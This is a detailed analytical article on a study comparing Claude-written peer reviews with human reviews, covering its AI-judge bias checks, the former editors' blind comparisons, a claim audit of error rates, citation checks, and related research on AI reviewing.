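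King and Worthington tested for a bias towards AI style by having Claude rewrite all 134 human reviews in an AI's style while keeping their arguments. According to 新智元, none of the rewritten reviews won, and their average rating fell from 5.93 to 5.87. If style explained most of the AI's lead, the rewritten reviews should have gained a point or two.

The test depends on Claude having kept the arguments intact. If Claude had improved them, the ratings should have gone up, and they did not. Claude might instead have weakened them, for example by turning a professor's sharp objection into a polite suggestion. That could have hidden a large benefit from the new style, but only if the weaker content lowered the ratings by almost exactly as much as the style raised them, which is unlikely.

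In another check, Claude and GPT swapped roles as reviewer and judge. Over 416 comparisons, AI reviews won more than 90% of the time with either model as judge, and the human review usually ranked last out of five. The result is less lopsided than the main one, but it suggests that a quirk of GPT-5.5 is unlikely to explain why the AI reviews won.

Weak reviews might also have lowered the human average. To test this, King and Worthington took the top-scoring 40% of human reviews and selected the 28 closest to the AI. Again the humans won none, and the highest-scoring human review was 0.7 points below the AI. This check is less independent than it looks if GPT-5.5's ratings determined which human reviews counted as the best, because a judge that undervalued a certain kind of expert comment would have excluded the reviews that contained it.

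### Long and generic reviews

A review can also do well by being long, or by making fluent comments that would apply to almost any paper. King and Worthington cite *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) on generic comments, but it is just as useful on length.

Fichtl and colleagues had three models (GPT-5, Llama 4 and Qwen3) review 50 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and 31 papers from the journal *Nature Communications*. They used the versions that the human reviewers had seen, since the faults may already have been fixed in later ones. They then split every review into individual concerns and measured how many of the weaknesses the human reviewers raised also appeared in the AI reviews.

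On the conference papers, GPT-5 covered 52% of the weaknesses that the human reviewers had raised between them, while a typical human reviewer covered 27% of those raised by the others. On the journal papers, the figures were 33% and 14%. GPT-5 also found a larger share of the essential concerns (46%) than of the minor ones (12%).

But GPT-5's conference reviews averaged 3,447 words, against 454 for the human reviews. Across the study, its reviews typically raised 36 separate concerns, and the human reviews 11. To correct for the difference, Fichtl and colleagues counted only as many weaknesses from each review as the average human reviewer of that paper had raised. If that number was eight, they worked out how much an average selection of eight of GPT-5's points would cover. On this measure GPT-5 did about as well as a human reviewer, so most of its advantage had come from making more points.

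The same could easily happen in the Harvard study, so its length check is important. King and Worthington kept only the 44 pairs in which the two reviews had similar word counts, and the AI won all 44. Those pairs are a third of the sample, so the check is less precise than the main result. If human reviews won 6.6% of such comparisons on average, they would still lose all 44 about one time in twenty (0.934⁴⁴ ≈ 0.05). A human win rate much higher than 6.6% is unlikely, so length can't be the main reason for the AI's lead.

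Reviews of equal length can still contain different numbers of points. If Claude made twelve points in the space a professor used for four, GPT-5.5 may have favored Claude's review for its breadth. That would be reasonable here, because rapidPeer asks its reviewers to be comprehensive. But an author might find four well-developed points more useful, especially if the professor explained how to fix each problem.

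The risk that generic reviews get high scores is harder to rule out. Fichtl and colleagues had GPT-5 read each manuscript with one review and rate the review overall and for understanding, coverage, evidence, constructiveness and conciseness. They warn that AI reviews can get high overall scores even when their criticisms are generic and poorly grounded in the manuscript and they are too positive about the paper. GPT-5 gave the conference papers an average score of 6.8, while human reviewers gave them 4.3. The other two models gave 7.9 and could barely tell accepted papers from rejected ones.

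Some of these faults matter less at rapidPeer, where reviewers don't recommend acceptance or rejection. The models were also weaker than Opus 4.8, and Fichtl and colleagues' results were mixed, since GPT-5's conference reviews were more detailed than the human ones by their measure. But the general warning applies to King and Worthington's overall ranking, in which GPT-5.5 had no access to the manuscript.

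King and Worthington therefore ran a later check in which the judge had the full manuscript. Dolan reports that the judge preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs and never preferred the human review in both orders. A judge with access to the paper should be less likely to favor vague comments that have little to do with it, so this result makes it less likely that Claude won with fluent writing that lacked substance.

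It is not conclusive, though, because Fichtl and colleagues also gave their judge the manuscript and still thought its overall scores could be too favorable to AI reviews. A judge that reads a long paper and gives a single verdict may not check each comment against the text. The claim audit checked individual statements, and Claude's lower error rate there is better evidence that its comments were about the papers it reviewed.

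### Do AI models share the same idea of a good review?

Li objects to AI judges because AI models produce similar judgments, a criticism he cites from Baumann and colleagues (2026). Claude and GPT-5.5 might rate the same comments as valuable and both be wrong.

Fichtl and colleagues found a difference between human and AI reviewers that could cause this kind of error. The human reviewers more often asked for a clarification or a change to the text, while the AI reviewers more often suggested further experiments or analyses. The AI reviewers also proposed an action for nearly every weakness they found, while the humans did so for 69%. If GPT-5.5 also favors extra work, it may prefer a review that asks for six months of it over one from an experienced colleague who saw that the paper mainly needed a clearer introduction. rapidPeer's early guidance warned human reviewers against the same habit.

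None of King and Worthington's checks with AI judges could detect a shared error like this. Rewriting a review doesn't change what it requests, and Claude may rate those requests as highly as GPT-5.5 does. The claim audit would not help much either, since a suggestion can be accurate about the paper and still waste the author's time. Human judges are the best test, and the former editors usually preferred the AI review too.

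### Who chose the review areas?

According to Erz, critics who read the study's appendix also object that a language model generated the dimensions on which the AI judge compared the reviews, and that nobody checked these against dimensions chosen by people. Researchers who use a model to classify things often have people classify a sample too, and report the agreement as a statistic such as kappa. Erz notes that the paper reports no such statistic for the dimensions.

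King and Worthington describe a smaller role for the model, which selected the review areas relevant to each paper. The areas came from rapidPeer's guidance for human reviewers, which is older than GPT-5.5. Jones (2026) reports in *AI Article Review "Better Than Humans at Their Best"* that both the AI judge and the former editors used the service's criteria. If the critics mean that a model invented the seven areas, they are almost certainly wrong.

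They still have a point about the lists for individual papers, which GPT-5.5 wrote without any reported check by people. It worked from the manuscript alone, so it couldn't tailor a list to favour one of the reviews. But it may have counted too many things as relevant. If it listed figures and tables as relevant to a paper with one unimportant chart, that would have put the human reviewers at a disadvantage, since they did worst in that area.

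Mistakes of this kind could have slightly exaggerated the AI's lead but not created it. The tuned reviews won at least 92% of comparisons in every area, so leaving out any of the areas would not have put the humans ahead. The overall ranking was also a separate judgment rather than a count of wins in the listed areas. Two social scientists could easily check a few dozen of the papers to see whether they would have chosen the same areas.

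The choice of these seven areas probably matters more than GPT-5.5's decisions about when to apply them, because the list favours reviews that cover many topics. A reviewer who spends two pages proving that a paper's central comparison is invalid may have helped the author greatly, but would probably lose on framing, communication, sources and figures. That would be fair, given rapidPeer's instructions. For an author who mainly wants to know whether the central argument is sound, the results for methods and weaknesses, where the AI won every time, are more relevant than the average across all seven areas.

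## What former journal editors preferred

To further check the AI judge for bias, King and Worthington had three former editors of major journals judge a sample of the pairs. The editors chose the AI review most of the time, though less often than GPT-5.5 did.

### How the editors compared the reviews

Dolan describes a web interface that showed the editors two reviews side by side without identifying their source. Each editor worked independently on 10 randomly selected pairs. They did not know that an AI had written one review in each pair.

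According to Jones, the editors judged the reviews by the same rapidPeer criteria as GPT-5.5. Without those criteria, an editor might have chosen, out of habit, whichever review made it easier to accept or reject the paper, which is not what rapidPeer's reviews are for. But the editors' choices can't reveal flaws in the criteria. If the criteria favour reviews that cover many topics, they do so whether a person or a model applies them.

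The editors chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments, or 87%. This is the lowest win rate in the main chart on King and Worthington's web page for the paper, where the others go up to 100%. Even if all four choices in favour of human reviews came from the same editor, that editor still chose the AI review for six pairs out of ten.

The editors may have recognised AI writing without being warned about it, since most academics have read plenty of it. It is hard to say how this would have affected their judgments, but many academics dislike the idea of AI reviewing, so an editor who guessed correctly was probably more likely to mark the review down than up.

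### How precise is the 87%?

King and Worthington reported their headline results as win percentages and average ratings, by Dolan's account. The counts are enough to calculate a margin of error. The Wilson formula, a standard choice for small samples, gives a 95% interval of

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share (26/30), n is the number of judgments (30) and z is 1.96. The result is about 70% to 95%. This interval is a new calculation from the published counts, not a figure from the paper. It means that if these editors had judged many more pairs, they would probably have chosen the AI review somewhere between 70% and 95% of the time.

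Even the bottom of that range shows a clear preference for the AI reviews. If the editors had chosen by coin toss, they would have picked the AI review 26 or more times in only about one of every 34,000 repeats of the study.

Both calculations assume that the 30 judgments were independent, which depends on whether the three editors saw the same pairs. The published accounts do not make this clear. Jones writes that the editors reviewed "10 randomly selected review pairs", which suggests one shared set. EconoTimes writes that each editor assessed 10 pairs, which could mean one shared set or three different ones. The test therefore covered between 10 and 30 pairs.

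Sharing would make the result less certain. Suppose one of the ten human reviews was unusually careless. All three editors would probably reject it, and one bad review would count as three wins for the AI. Statisticians adjust for this by working out how many independent judgments the data are worth:

effective number = 30 / (1 + 2r)

Here r is the correlation between two editors' choices on the same pair. If r were 0.5, the 30 judgments would count as 15 independent ones, and the interval would widen to about 62% to 96%. If r were 1, they would count as 10, and the interval would be about 56% to 97%. That last case is slightly too pessimistic, because three editors who always agreed on ten shared pairs would produce a total that is a multiple of three, and the actual total was 26.

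### How often did the editors agree?

None of the accounts gives the editors' rate of agreement. If they saw 30 different pairs, there is no such rate, because no two editors judged the same thing. If they shared ten pairs, the four choices for human reviews can only have fallen in four ways:

| Choices for the human review | Pairs the AI won by majority | Pairs on which all three agreed | How often two editors agreed |
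|---|---|---|---|
| One in each of four pairs | 10 | 6 | 73% |
| Two in one pair, one in each of two others | 9 | 7 | 80% |
| Two in each of two pairs | 8 | 8 | 87% |
| Three in one pair, one in another | 9 | 9 | 93% |

These agreement rates look high, but most of the agreement could arise simply because the editors all liked the AI reviews. Two editors who each chose the AI review 87% of the time, regardless of the pair, would agree on 77% of pairs by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, therefore ranges from about −0.15 to 0.71 across the four cases. In the first case, the editors all liked AI reviews but didn't agree on which human reviews were good. In the last, all three recognised the same human review as the better one.

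The last case would be the most interesting, because three experienced people would have independently preferred the same human review. King and Worthington could then look at what that reviewer did that Claude did not.

Because several votes were about the same pair, the evidence could be much weaker than 26 out of 30 suggests. If the AI won only 8 of the 10 pairs by majority vote, the result would still favour it, but a fair coin would do at least as well about one time in 18.

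None of these calculations accounts for differences between editors. Three people are too few to represent journal editors in general, and editors in different fields may want different things from a review. The test would have been more informative if 15 editors had judged two pairs each, for the same total number of judgments.

### What the editors could not judge

The editors had not read the manuscripts. Li argues that they could not truly evaluate the scientific depth of the reviews because they did not know the papers as closely as an author or dedicated reviewer would.

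An editor who sees only the two reviews can still easily tell whether each is clear, specific and polite, and whether it suggests how to fix the problems it raises. Someone who has handled hundreds of reviews can also recognise the kind of criticism that could be enough to reject a paper, such as a claim that the policy under study also affected the comparison group.

But the editor can't tell whether the criticism is true. The author may have chosen a comparison group in another country for that reason and explained it on page 9, in which case the false criticism would make the review look sharper than it was. The editor also can't tell what both reviewers missed, or whether a reviewer spent two pages on side issues while ignoring the paper's main weakness.

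Per Engzell and other critics also objected, after reading the study's appendix, that the editors were probably not experts in the papers' subjects. Erz reports this objection and says that such judges may have lacked the context to compare the reviews properly. Random selection makes a lack of expertise very likely, because nobody is an expert in every kind of paper that rapidPeer receives.

Journal editors often have to weigh reviews of papers outside their own specialty, but they can normally look at the manuscript, and they know who wrote each review. An editor who doesn't understand a technical dispute can trust the reviewer who has worked on the problem for 20 years. The blind test withheld both the manuscripts and the reviewers' identities, though it only had to hide the identities.

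The claim audit is the best available evidence against the objection that the editors, who did not have the manuscripts, were simply fooled by confident mistakes. The AI reviews had about a third of the human error rate, which makes this unlikely. Not having the manuscripts may even have helped the human reviews, because it hid errors that were more common in them.

This reply has a small gap. The audit covered the matched reviews, but the editors probably saw the tuned ones, since their result appears in the same chart as GPT-5.5's verdict on the tuned reviews. The tuned reviews may have had a somewhat different error rate, though there is no obvious reason for it to be three times as high.

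A larger gap is that the audit didn't measure depth. If Claude made 15 correct but minor comments and the professor made one that changed the whole paper, the audit would count every statement equally. GPT-5.5 also preferred the AI reviews when it had the full manuscripts, but it may miss the same things as Claude, so Li's point about depth stands. However, it would explain the editors' choices only if AI reviews look much deeper than they are, because missing information alone should have made the editors less certain rather than pushing them so strongly towards the AI.

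It would help to know why the editors chose as they did. The chart's caption, which Turner reproduces, lists the editors under the overall evaluations and lists the seven review areas separately. The editors may have preferred a review overall because it criticized the methods better, which would matter a great deal to authors, or because it was written more clearly, which would matter much less.

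### What the editors add to the AI judge's verdict

The former editors chose the AI review more than six times as often as the human one. This result matters mainly because it rules out the idea that only an AI would prefer these AI reviews. If the human and AI reviews were equally good and GPT-5.5 picked the AI ones only because of Claude's writing style, people who did not prefer that style should have split their choices about evenly.

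The editors may also have been biased, since people can mistake polish for substance, especially when they can't check the substance. King and Worthington used AI judges to check the effects of length and AI style. Their checks show that these features did not drive GPT-5.5's choices, but don't rule out an effect on the editors.

The editors preferred the AI review in 87% of pairs, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.5. Because GPT-5.5 almost never chose the human review, the editors' choice of it in 4 out of 30 pairs is a real difference, not just chance. The editors may have been less consistent. If they found eight of the 30 choices too close to call and guessed, they would have chosen the human review about four times even if the AI review was slightly better in every pair. Alternatively, some human reviews may really have been better, and GPT-5.5 failed to detect this.

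King and Worthington could investigate this with their existing data. If the editors preferred the human review mainly in pairs that GPT-5.5 rated as close, the editors and the model were probably responding to similar qualities. If GPT-5.5 rated the AI review much higher in those pairs, the editors may have noticed something the model undervalues.

For now, the editors' figure is the better guide to how often a person would prefer the AI review, despite its wide margin of error. The share of cases in which the human review is better is probably closer to about one in eight than to zero.

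### What a stronger test would look like

The obvious improvement is to use judges who know the papers. Li found that most studies of AI reviewing use AI judges, and that the few that use authors or peer reviewers have mixed results.

Authors know their papers best, but those in the Harvard study have already read their human reviews and might recognise them, so a fair test would need new submissions. rapidPeer could send each author a human and an AI review together, in random order and in the same format, and ask which was more useful. Estimating a win rate of about 87% to within five percentage points requires roughly 180 independent judgments, or at least nine years of submissions at fewer than 20 papers a year.

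Subject experts could do it much faster, since King and Worthington already have 134 pairs. One specialist per pair, with time to read the manuscript, would be enough to measure a win rate near 87% to within about six points. Each specialist could write down the paper's most serious problem before seeing either review. Counting how often the AI and human reviews identified that problem would test their depth directly, which neither the editors nor the audit did. Having a second specialist read some of the papers would show how far experts agree on the most serious problem.

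King and Worthington could also use the test to measure how much reading the paper matters, by giving the manuscripts to a random half of the judges and comparing the two groups' choices. If Li is right, the AI would do clearly worse among judges who had read the paper. The audit suggests it might do better, because those judges would notice more of the human reviewers' mistakes.

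## How often the reviews were wrong

GPT-5.5 and the former editors judged the reviews without seeing the manuscripts, so they could have preferred a review full of confident mistakes. King and Worthington therefore checked the reviews' claims about each paper against the paper itself. The error rate of the AI reviews was about a third that of the human reviews. This may be the study's most surprising result, because confident error was one of the main objections to AI reviewing.

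### How the claim audit worked

The audit covered the human reviews and Claude's matched reviews. According to 新智元, King and Worthington split each review into individual statements, hid where each statement came from, and had a language model check it against the manuscript.

A statement counted as wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it, and as unverifiable if the manuscript did not contain enough evidence to judge it. According to EconoTimes, unverifiable statements stayed in the total but did not count as errors.

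To take an invented example, suppose a reviewer writes: "The survey of 1,200 voters is impressive, but the author never repeats the analysis without the capital city, and most researchers have stopped using this measure of trust." That sentence contains three claims:

- The survey covers 1,200 voters. This is correct if the methods section gives the same number.
- The author never repeats the analysis without the capital. This is wrong if section 5 does exactly that.
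- Most researchers have stopped using the measure. This is unverifiable, because the manuscript can't show what other researchers do.

新智元's example of an error is also a false claim that something is missing, in this case robustness checks. A professor who reads a long paper over two evenings can easily make this mistake, because skipping or forgetting one page is enough. Claude had the whole text available while it wrote, which probably explains part of its advantage.

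### The counts

| | Human reviews | Matched AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments | 956 | 1,039 |
| Found wrong | 152 | 57 |
| Error rate | 15.9% | 5.5% |
| Reviews with at least one error | 64.2% | 37.1% |

Dividing 5.5 by 15.9 gives 0.35, or roughly a third.

According to EconoTimes, the 1,039 AI assessments cover 959 distinct claims. The other 80 are almost certainly repeats from the ten manuscripts with two human reviews, because the claims in their AI reviews were counted twice. The 124 AI reviews contained an average of 7.7 claims each, so ten of them would contain about 77, close to the 80 repeats. The repeats hardly affect the result, since even 57 errors among 959 claims would be a rate of 5.9%.

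Seven or eight claims is few for a two-page review. Much of the rest was presumably advice and opinion, which can't be checked against a manuscript.

The share of reviews with an error is a useful check on the main figure because the statements in one review are not independent. For example, a reviewer who misunderstands how the author chose the sample may make three false statements about it. Of the 134 human reviews, 86 (64%) contained an error, compared with 46 of the 124 AI reviews (37%). The gap is 27 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 15 to 39, so chance can't plausibly explain it.

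Errors were spread widely across the human reviews, not confined to a few careless reviewers. At least one error appeared in 64% of the reviews. If every claim had the same 15.9% chance of being wrong, about 70% of reviews with seven claims would contain an error (1 − 0.841⁷ ≈ 0.70).

Most of the authors who answered rapidPeer's survey were happy with their reviews despite the errors. Only 48 human reviews had no errors, but 65 authors rated their review as high or very high quality. If each answer was about a different review, at least 17 of those authors had received a review with a mistake. Authors can overlook one false complaint when the rest of the review is helpful.

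### Can a model do the checking?

Because a language model checked the statements, it might have been biased towards AI writing, as the AI judge could have been. Hiding the origin of the statements and asking a narrow factual question about each one helps reduce this risk. The more serious risk is that Claude and the checking model both misunderstood a difficult passage. The checking model would then accept Claude's mistake and might mark a professor's correct statement as wrong.

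King and Worthington tested the checking model in two ways, according to 新智元. People rechecked 90 of its verdicts and agreed with 87. In the other three, the model had wrongly faulted Claude, so Claude's true error rate may be slightly below 5.5%. King and Worthington also planted in the reviews 258 statements whose meaning they had reversed by changing a few words. The model caught all of them and misjudged none of 258 true statements.

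The planted statements were probably easier to catch than real errors, because a reversed sentence contradicts the text. The check by hand is more informative because it used real verdicts. For Claude to have been wrong as often as the humans, about 165 of its 1,039 assessments would have to be errors. The model checking them would then have missed 108 errors among the 982 assessments it did not mark wrong, or 11%. Even if only 30 of the 90 verdicts that people rechecked were on such assessments, they would have had about a 97% chance of finding at least one missed error. They found none.

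This makes it unlikely that the checking model created the gap. It is less reassuring about hard technical passages, because a person rechecking the verdict could also misread them. The papers' own authors would be best able to settle those cases.

### What the strict rule lets through

Counting a statement as wrong only when the manuscript contradicts it avoids penalizing reviewers for claims that nobody can check. But it also lets reviewers lower their error rate by making vague or unverifiable statements.

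Vagueness could explain Claude's lower error rate only if most of its statements were too vague to verify. Even if every human statement was verifiable, about two thirds of Claude's would have to be unverifiable for its error rate on the rest to reach the human rate of 15.9%. The share would have to be higher if some human statements were unverifiable too.

Invented claims are harder to classify. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, describes asking Claude in April to summarise a paper Illingworth had co-written. Claude replied that the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper was a qualitative study of poetry workshops about environmental change and did not look at memory. A checker might call Claude's statement wrong, because the paper reports different findings, or unverifiable, because no sentence in the paper contradicts it.

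A reviewer can also exaggerate a paper's scope without saying anything the manuscript directly contradicts. For example, a reviewer might describe a study of voters in one Brazilian state as a study of how voters respond to corruption. Dolan mentions an analysis in which chatbots often overgeneralised scientific findings when summarising research.

The rule may therefore be a little lenient towards faults typical of language models. This probably doesn't matter much here, because Claude had the full manuscript and so was less likely to make things up than a model working from memory. A stricter audit could count an unsupported description of the paper as an error in its own right.

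### Did Claude invent any sources?

King and Worthington separately checked whether the references in the tuned reviews existed. These reviews cited 651 works with a DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) or an arXiv number (the equivalent on a large preprint server). King and Worthington looked up each work in databases and found all of them, so the true rate of invented references is very likely below 0.5%.

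Invented references have been among the most embarrassing failures of AI. *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...* (Hale, June 2026) described one such failure at the consulting firm KPMG and included a warning from GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, that invented citations were increasing. An author who trusts a review and cites a non-existent article from it could be embarrassed in the same way, and even a careful author would waste time looking for the article.

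Web search alone does not ensure accurate citations. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search engines and found all of them bad at citing news. But King and Worthington's tuned prompt was stricter about sources than an ordinary search request. Their result shows that a strong model with search and firm instructions can avoid inventing sources, although the check left out references without an identifier, which many books lack.

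A source can exist without supporting the claim it is cited for. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) reports an analysis in which one in nine claims in the summaries had no support in the cited source. King and Worthington therefore also checked a sample of the places where Claude used a reference. In 99 of the 100 that could be judged, the reference fitted the point Claude was making.

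That is a very good result, though fitting the point may be a lower standard than supporting it. An article on voter turnout in Brazil could be relevant to a paper on the same subject but not contain the finding the reviewer attributes to it. This is usually a small problem in a pre-submission review, because the author will want to read the article before citing it.

### Accurate reviews can still be poor ones

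A review can avoid false statements and still miss the paper's biggest problem. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each of 200 articles published in 2026 by 20 science and medical journals, and had four current models review them. The best model caught 60.5% of the flaws and the worst 17.0%. Godlee and colleagues found that human reviewers miss most planted flaws. The claim audit can't show whether Claude or the professors missed more, because an overlooked flaw leaves no statement to check.

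Accurate criticism may also be trivial, like the complaint about the undefined plus sign, which would easily pass the audit. Jiang (2026), in *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, studied 2,000 papers from four AI and language-technology conferences and found that the latest GPT and Claude models drew about half or more of their criticisms from the appendix, compared with 8.4% for human reviewers. The models often criticized fine technical details that were not central to the paper, while the humans concentrated on the paper's presentation and core idea. Li notes that authors who received AI reviews at AAAI's 2026 conference ranked nitpicking among the reviews' top three weaknesses.

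Claude did not have the supplementary files in the Harvard study, so it had less of this material to examine. But the matched reviews were also written without the tuned prompt's instruction about priorities.

Trivial criticisms could lower a reviewer's error rate, because small claims are often safer. A reviewer who writes that table 2 lacks a note on sample size will rarely be wrong. Claiming that the author's argument depends on an unstated assumption is more useful but riskier. James Zou told Stanford HAI that AI is strongest on objective, checkable inconsistencies, such as a number in a table that does not match the text. If Claude made more claims of that sort than the professors did, its error rate was lower partly because its claims were easier to get right.

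King and Worthington could test this with their existing data by asking independent experts to rate how much each of the roughly 1,900 distinct claims mattered to the paper, without knowing whether Claude or a human made it or whether it was right. If Claude's error rate were still about a third of the human rate among the most important claims, the objection would fail. For now, the objection is a reason to doubt the exact ratio, but Claude and the human reviewers would have to make very different kinds of claims for it to explain a threefold gap.

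The audit is weakest on claims about the wider field. A reviewer may say that a method is unreliable in small samples, or that someone published the same finding in 2014, and such claims usually can't be checked against the manuscript alone. Mistakes in these claims are also the most likely to do harm. Authors can ignore a reviewer who overlooked part of their manuscript, but they may believe a false statement about statistics and change a sound analysis. The check on references covers a small part of this problem, and covering more would require specialists to check the reviews against the literature as well as the manuscript.

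A human reviewer's mistake can show the author what other readers might misunderstand. If a paid expert who was asked to read the whole paper misses the robustness checks in section 5, other readers may miss them too, and the author might want to mention them in the introduction. Claude's mistakes are a less reliable guide to what human readers will misunderstand. The human reviews were therefore probably a little more helpful than you would expect from their 15.9% error rate, although an author has to recognise a mistake to learn from it.

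## How the result compares with other studies

Researchers have compared AI and human reviews in medicine, computer science, economics and the natural sciences. Most found AI better on some measures and worse on others. None of the main studies found anything close to King and Worthington's 134 wins out of 134.

The early results were mixed. According to *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026), a survey of the field, Liang and colleagues found that 57.4% of researchers thought GPT-4's feedback was helpful. They also found that 82.4% thought it more beneficial than some human reviews, but that is a low bar, since some human reviews are only two lines long. In *Can AI Replace Human Peer Reviewers?*, Pichappan and Pichappan had five experts score 141 reviews of 62 computing manuscripts. The human reviews averaged 3.98 and the AI reviews 3.15, but one of the four AI systems was ChatGPT 3.5,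 which was already far behind the best.

### Reviews of 82 papers from the Nature journals

The most careful comparison is *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* by Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026). It covers 82 papers in the physical, biological and health sciences, 73 of them from *Nature Communications* and the rest from *Nature* and its other sister journals. Each paper had published human reviews, and its authors had posted the manuscript online before review, so the AI reviewers could work from the same version as the human reviewers.

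GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each reviewed the papers. They could open the supplementary files and any submitted code, run programs, and search the web. Kim and colleagues blocked the publishers' websites so that the models could not look up the published papers or their reviews. Each model could give at most five criticisms and had to support them with quotations.

Forty-five scientists, each matched to papers in their own subfield, spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms. They first decided whether each criticism was correct and clearly stated. They rated the significance of those that were, and for those at least marginally significant, they decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. A criticism passed the composite test if it was correct, highly significant and well supported. The scientists also named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper, and said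 which AI reviews were at least as good as each.

| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Criticisms passing the composite test | Papers where the AI matched or beat the top-rated human | Papers where the AI matched or beat the lowest-rated human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% | | |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% | 48.6% | 73.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% | 32.1% | 68.8% |
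| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% | 30.3% | 59.6% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% | | |

GPT-5.2 beat the top-rated human on the composite by about 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 3 to 20. The other two models' leads could easily be due to chance. All three models made more mistakes than the top-rated human but raised more significant problems when they were right.

AI did less well when the scientists judged whole reviews. GPT-5.2 had a higher share of good criticisms than the top-rated human, but the scientists thought its review was at least as good as the human's on slightly under half of the papers, probably because it made fewer criticisms. Dividing the published counts by the number of times a scientist rated each paper gives an average of about five criticisms that passed the composite test in each top-rated human review, compared with 2.4 in each GPT-5.2 review.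 An author would often prefer five good points mixed with five weaker ones to a short list with two or three good ones.

The limit of five criticisms therefore lowered the AI reviewers' totals. It may have raised their percentages, because a reviewer who can make only five points will leave out minor ones such as typos. In a later test, Kim and colleagues allowed GPT-5.4 to make up to fifteen criticisms. It made about twice as many as before, and the share that passed rose slightly, from 93.8% to 95.5%. An AI judge did the scoring that time, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain, but they suggest that a longer AI review isn't necessarily worse.

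Two scientists independently rated 27 of the papers. They agreed 86% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, but only 60% of the time on how significant it was. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.3 for both, partly because most criticisms were correct and so two raters would often agree by chance. Even specialists in the same subfield evidently disagree about what matters in a paper. Unlike the former editors in the Harvard study, the scientists could also tell which reviews came from AI, so strong views about AI may have affected their ratings.

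### Where the AI reviewers went wrong

The scientists' written comments show what kinds of mistakes led to the ratings. Kim and colleagues sorted 260 comments about the AI reviewers' faults into 16 types. The most common, with 54 comments, was ignorance of a field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing everything an outsider would need to reproduce its analysis. The criticism was accurate, but nobody in the field would have asked for the change. A scientist replied that the research collaboration at CERN keeps this material internally and does not expect authors to release it.

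In another 46 comments, the AI reviewer made demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope. In 37 more, it said that something was missing when the paper contained it. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 complained that a study of future air pollution in China had not corrected a known bias in its climate models, but the paper devoted an equation and several lines to that correction.

In 新智元's example from the Harvard study, a human reviewer also committed this last fault, overlooking robustness checks. Kim and colleagues attribute it in AI reviewers to the models' limited working memory. An AI reviewer that reads a long paper, its supplements and its code can run out of room and have to replace some of what it has read with a summary. In the Harvard study's matched condition, Claude had only one manuscript to read, which may partly explain why it made fewer mistakes.

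Scientists also praised the AI reviewers for diligence, especially in checking statistics and reading code. One was impressed that GPT-5.2 compared a paper's equations with its program, and admitted to not doing this regularly because it takes so long. rapidPeer's reviewers may have seen supplementary files, but Claude did not, so the Harvard study didn't test one of the things AI reviewers do best.

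### How much AI reviewers repeat one another

Kim and colleagues also measured how often two reviewers made the same point. They paired each criticism with every criticism other reviewers made of the same paper, and GPT-5.4 classified the resulting 65,704 pairs. Two criticisms counted as the same only if they made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. For example, a request for error bars in figure 2 and a complaint about its colours would not count as the same. GPT-5.4's classifications matched human ones on 92.7% of a test set, and Kim and colleagues corrected the results for its errors.

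When both reviewers were AI, 21.0% of the pairs matched, compared with 3.1% when both were human. (The detailed results give 20.9% and 3.4%.) The low human figure means that human reviewers of the same paper mostly write about different things.

However, the sevenfold gap partly reflects the length of the reviews. If two reviewers make four points each and share two, they match on 2 of 16 possible pairs, or 12.5%. If they make eight points each and share four, they match on only 4 of 64, or 6.25%, although they still share half their points. The AI reviews averaged 4.2 criticisms and the human ones 8.8, so a rough correction for length would reduce the gap from about seven times to about three, which is still large.

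A second measure leads to a similar conclusion. A single AI reviewer raised about 27% of the criticisms in a human review, and three AI reviewers together raised 46%. If each had found a random 27%, the three would have covered about 61% (1 − 0.73³ ≈ 0.61). Some of the shortfall must come from human criticisms that are hard for any model to think of, and some from models raising the same criticisms as each other.

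A second human reviewer raised 25.8% of the first one's criticisms, and an AI reviewer raised almost the same share. About a quarter of the AI criticisms had no human counterpart. Of these, 82% were correct, though the scientists rated them highly significant a little less often than the others. A human and an AI reviewer therefore make a more varied pair than two AI reviewers.

According to Scalene (2026), a newsletter about peer review, another paper from May, *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, argues that reviewers must be diverse and hard to manipulate before anyone automates reviewing, and that current AI systems are neither.

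### A conference that gave every paper an AI review

Kim and colleagues had to recruit scientists and give them hours of work, whereas *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) studied AI reviewing at a real conference. In late 2025, AAAI gave one AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review in the main track of its 2026 meeting. Generating the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper.

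The system reviewed each paper in five stages, covering the problem it addressed, its presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could search for related work and run code to check mathematics, and it criticised its own draft before finishing. Each paper also received at least two human reviews. The AI reviews were clearly labelled and gave no score or recommendation.

In 5,834 survey responses, each about one review, authors and committee members rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews did better on six. Their largest leads were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points), raising points the reader had not considered (0.61), and suggesting improvements to the presentation (0.54). Human reviews did better on the other three, because respondents thought AI reviews were more likely to exaggerate minor issues (0.38), contain technical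 errors (0.22), and make unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

The respondents chose whether to answer and knew which reviews came from AI. The mix of respondents also differed between the two types of review. Authors gave 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews, where most responses came from committee members. Comparing the two types of review within each group would avoid this difference, and Biswas and colleagues report that authors preferred AI reviews more strongly than committee members did.

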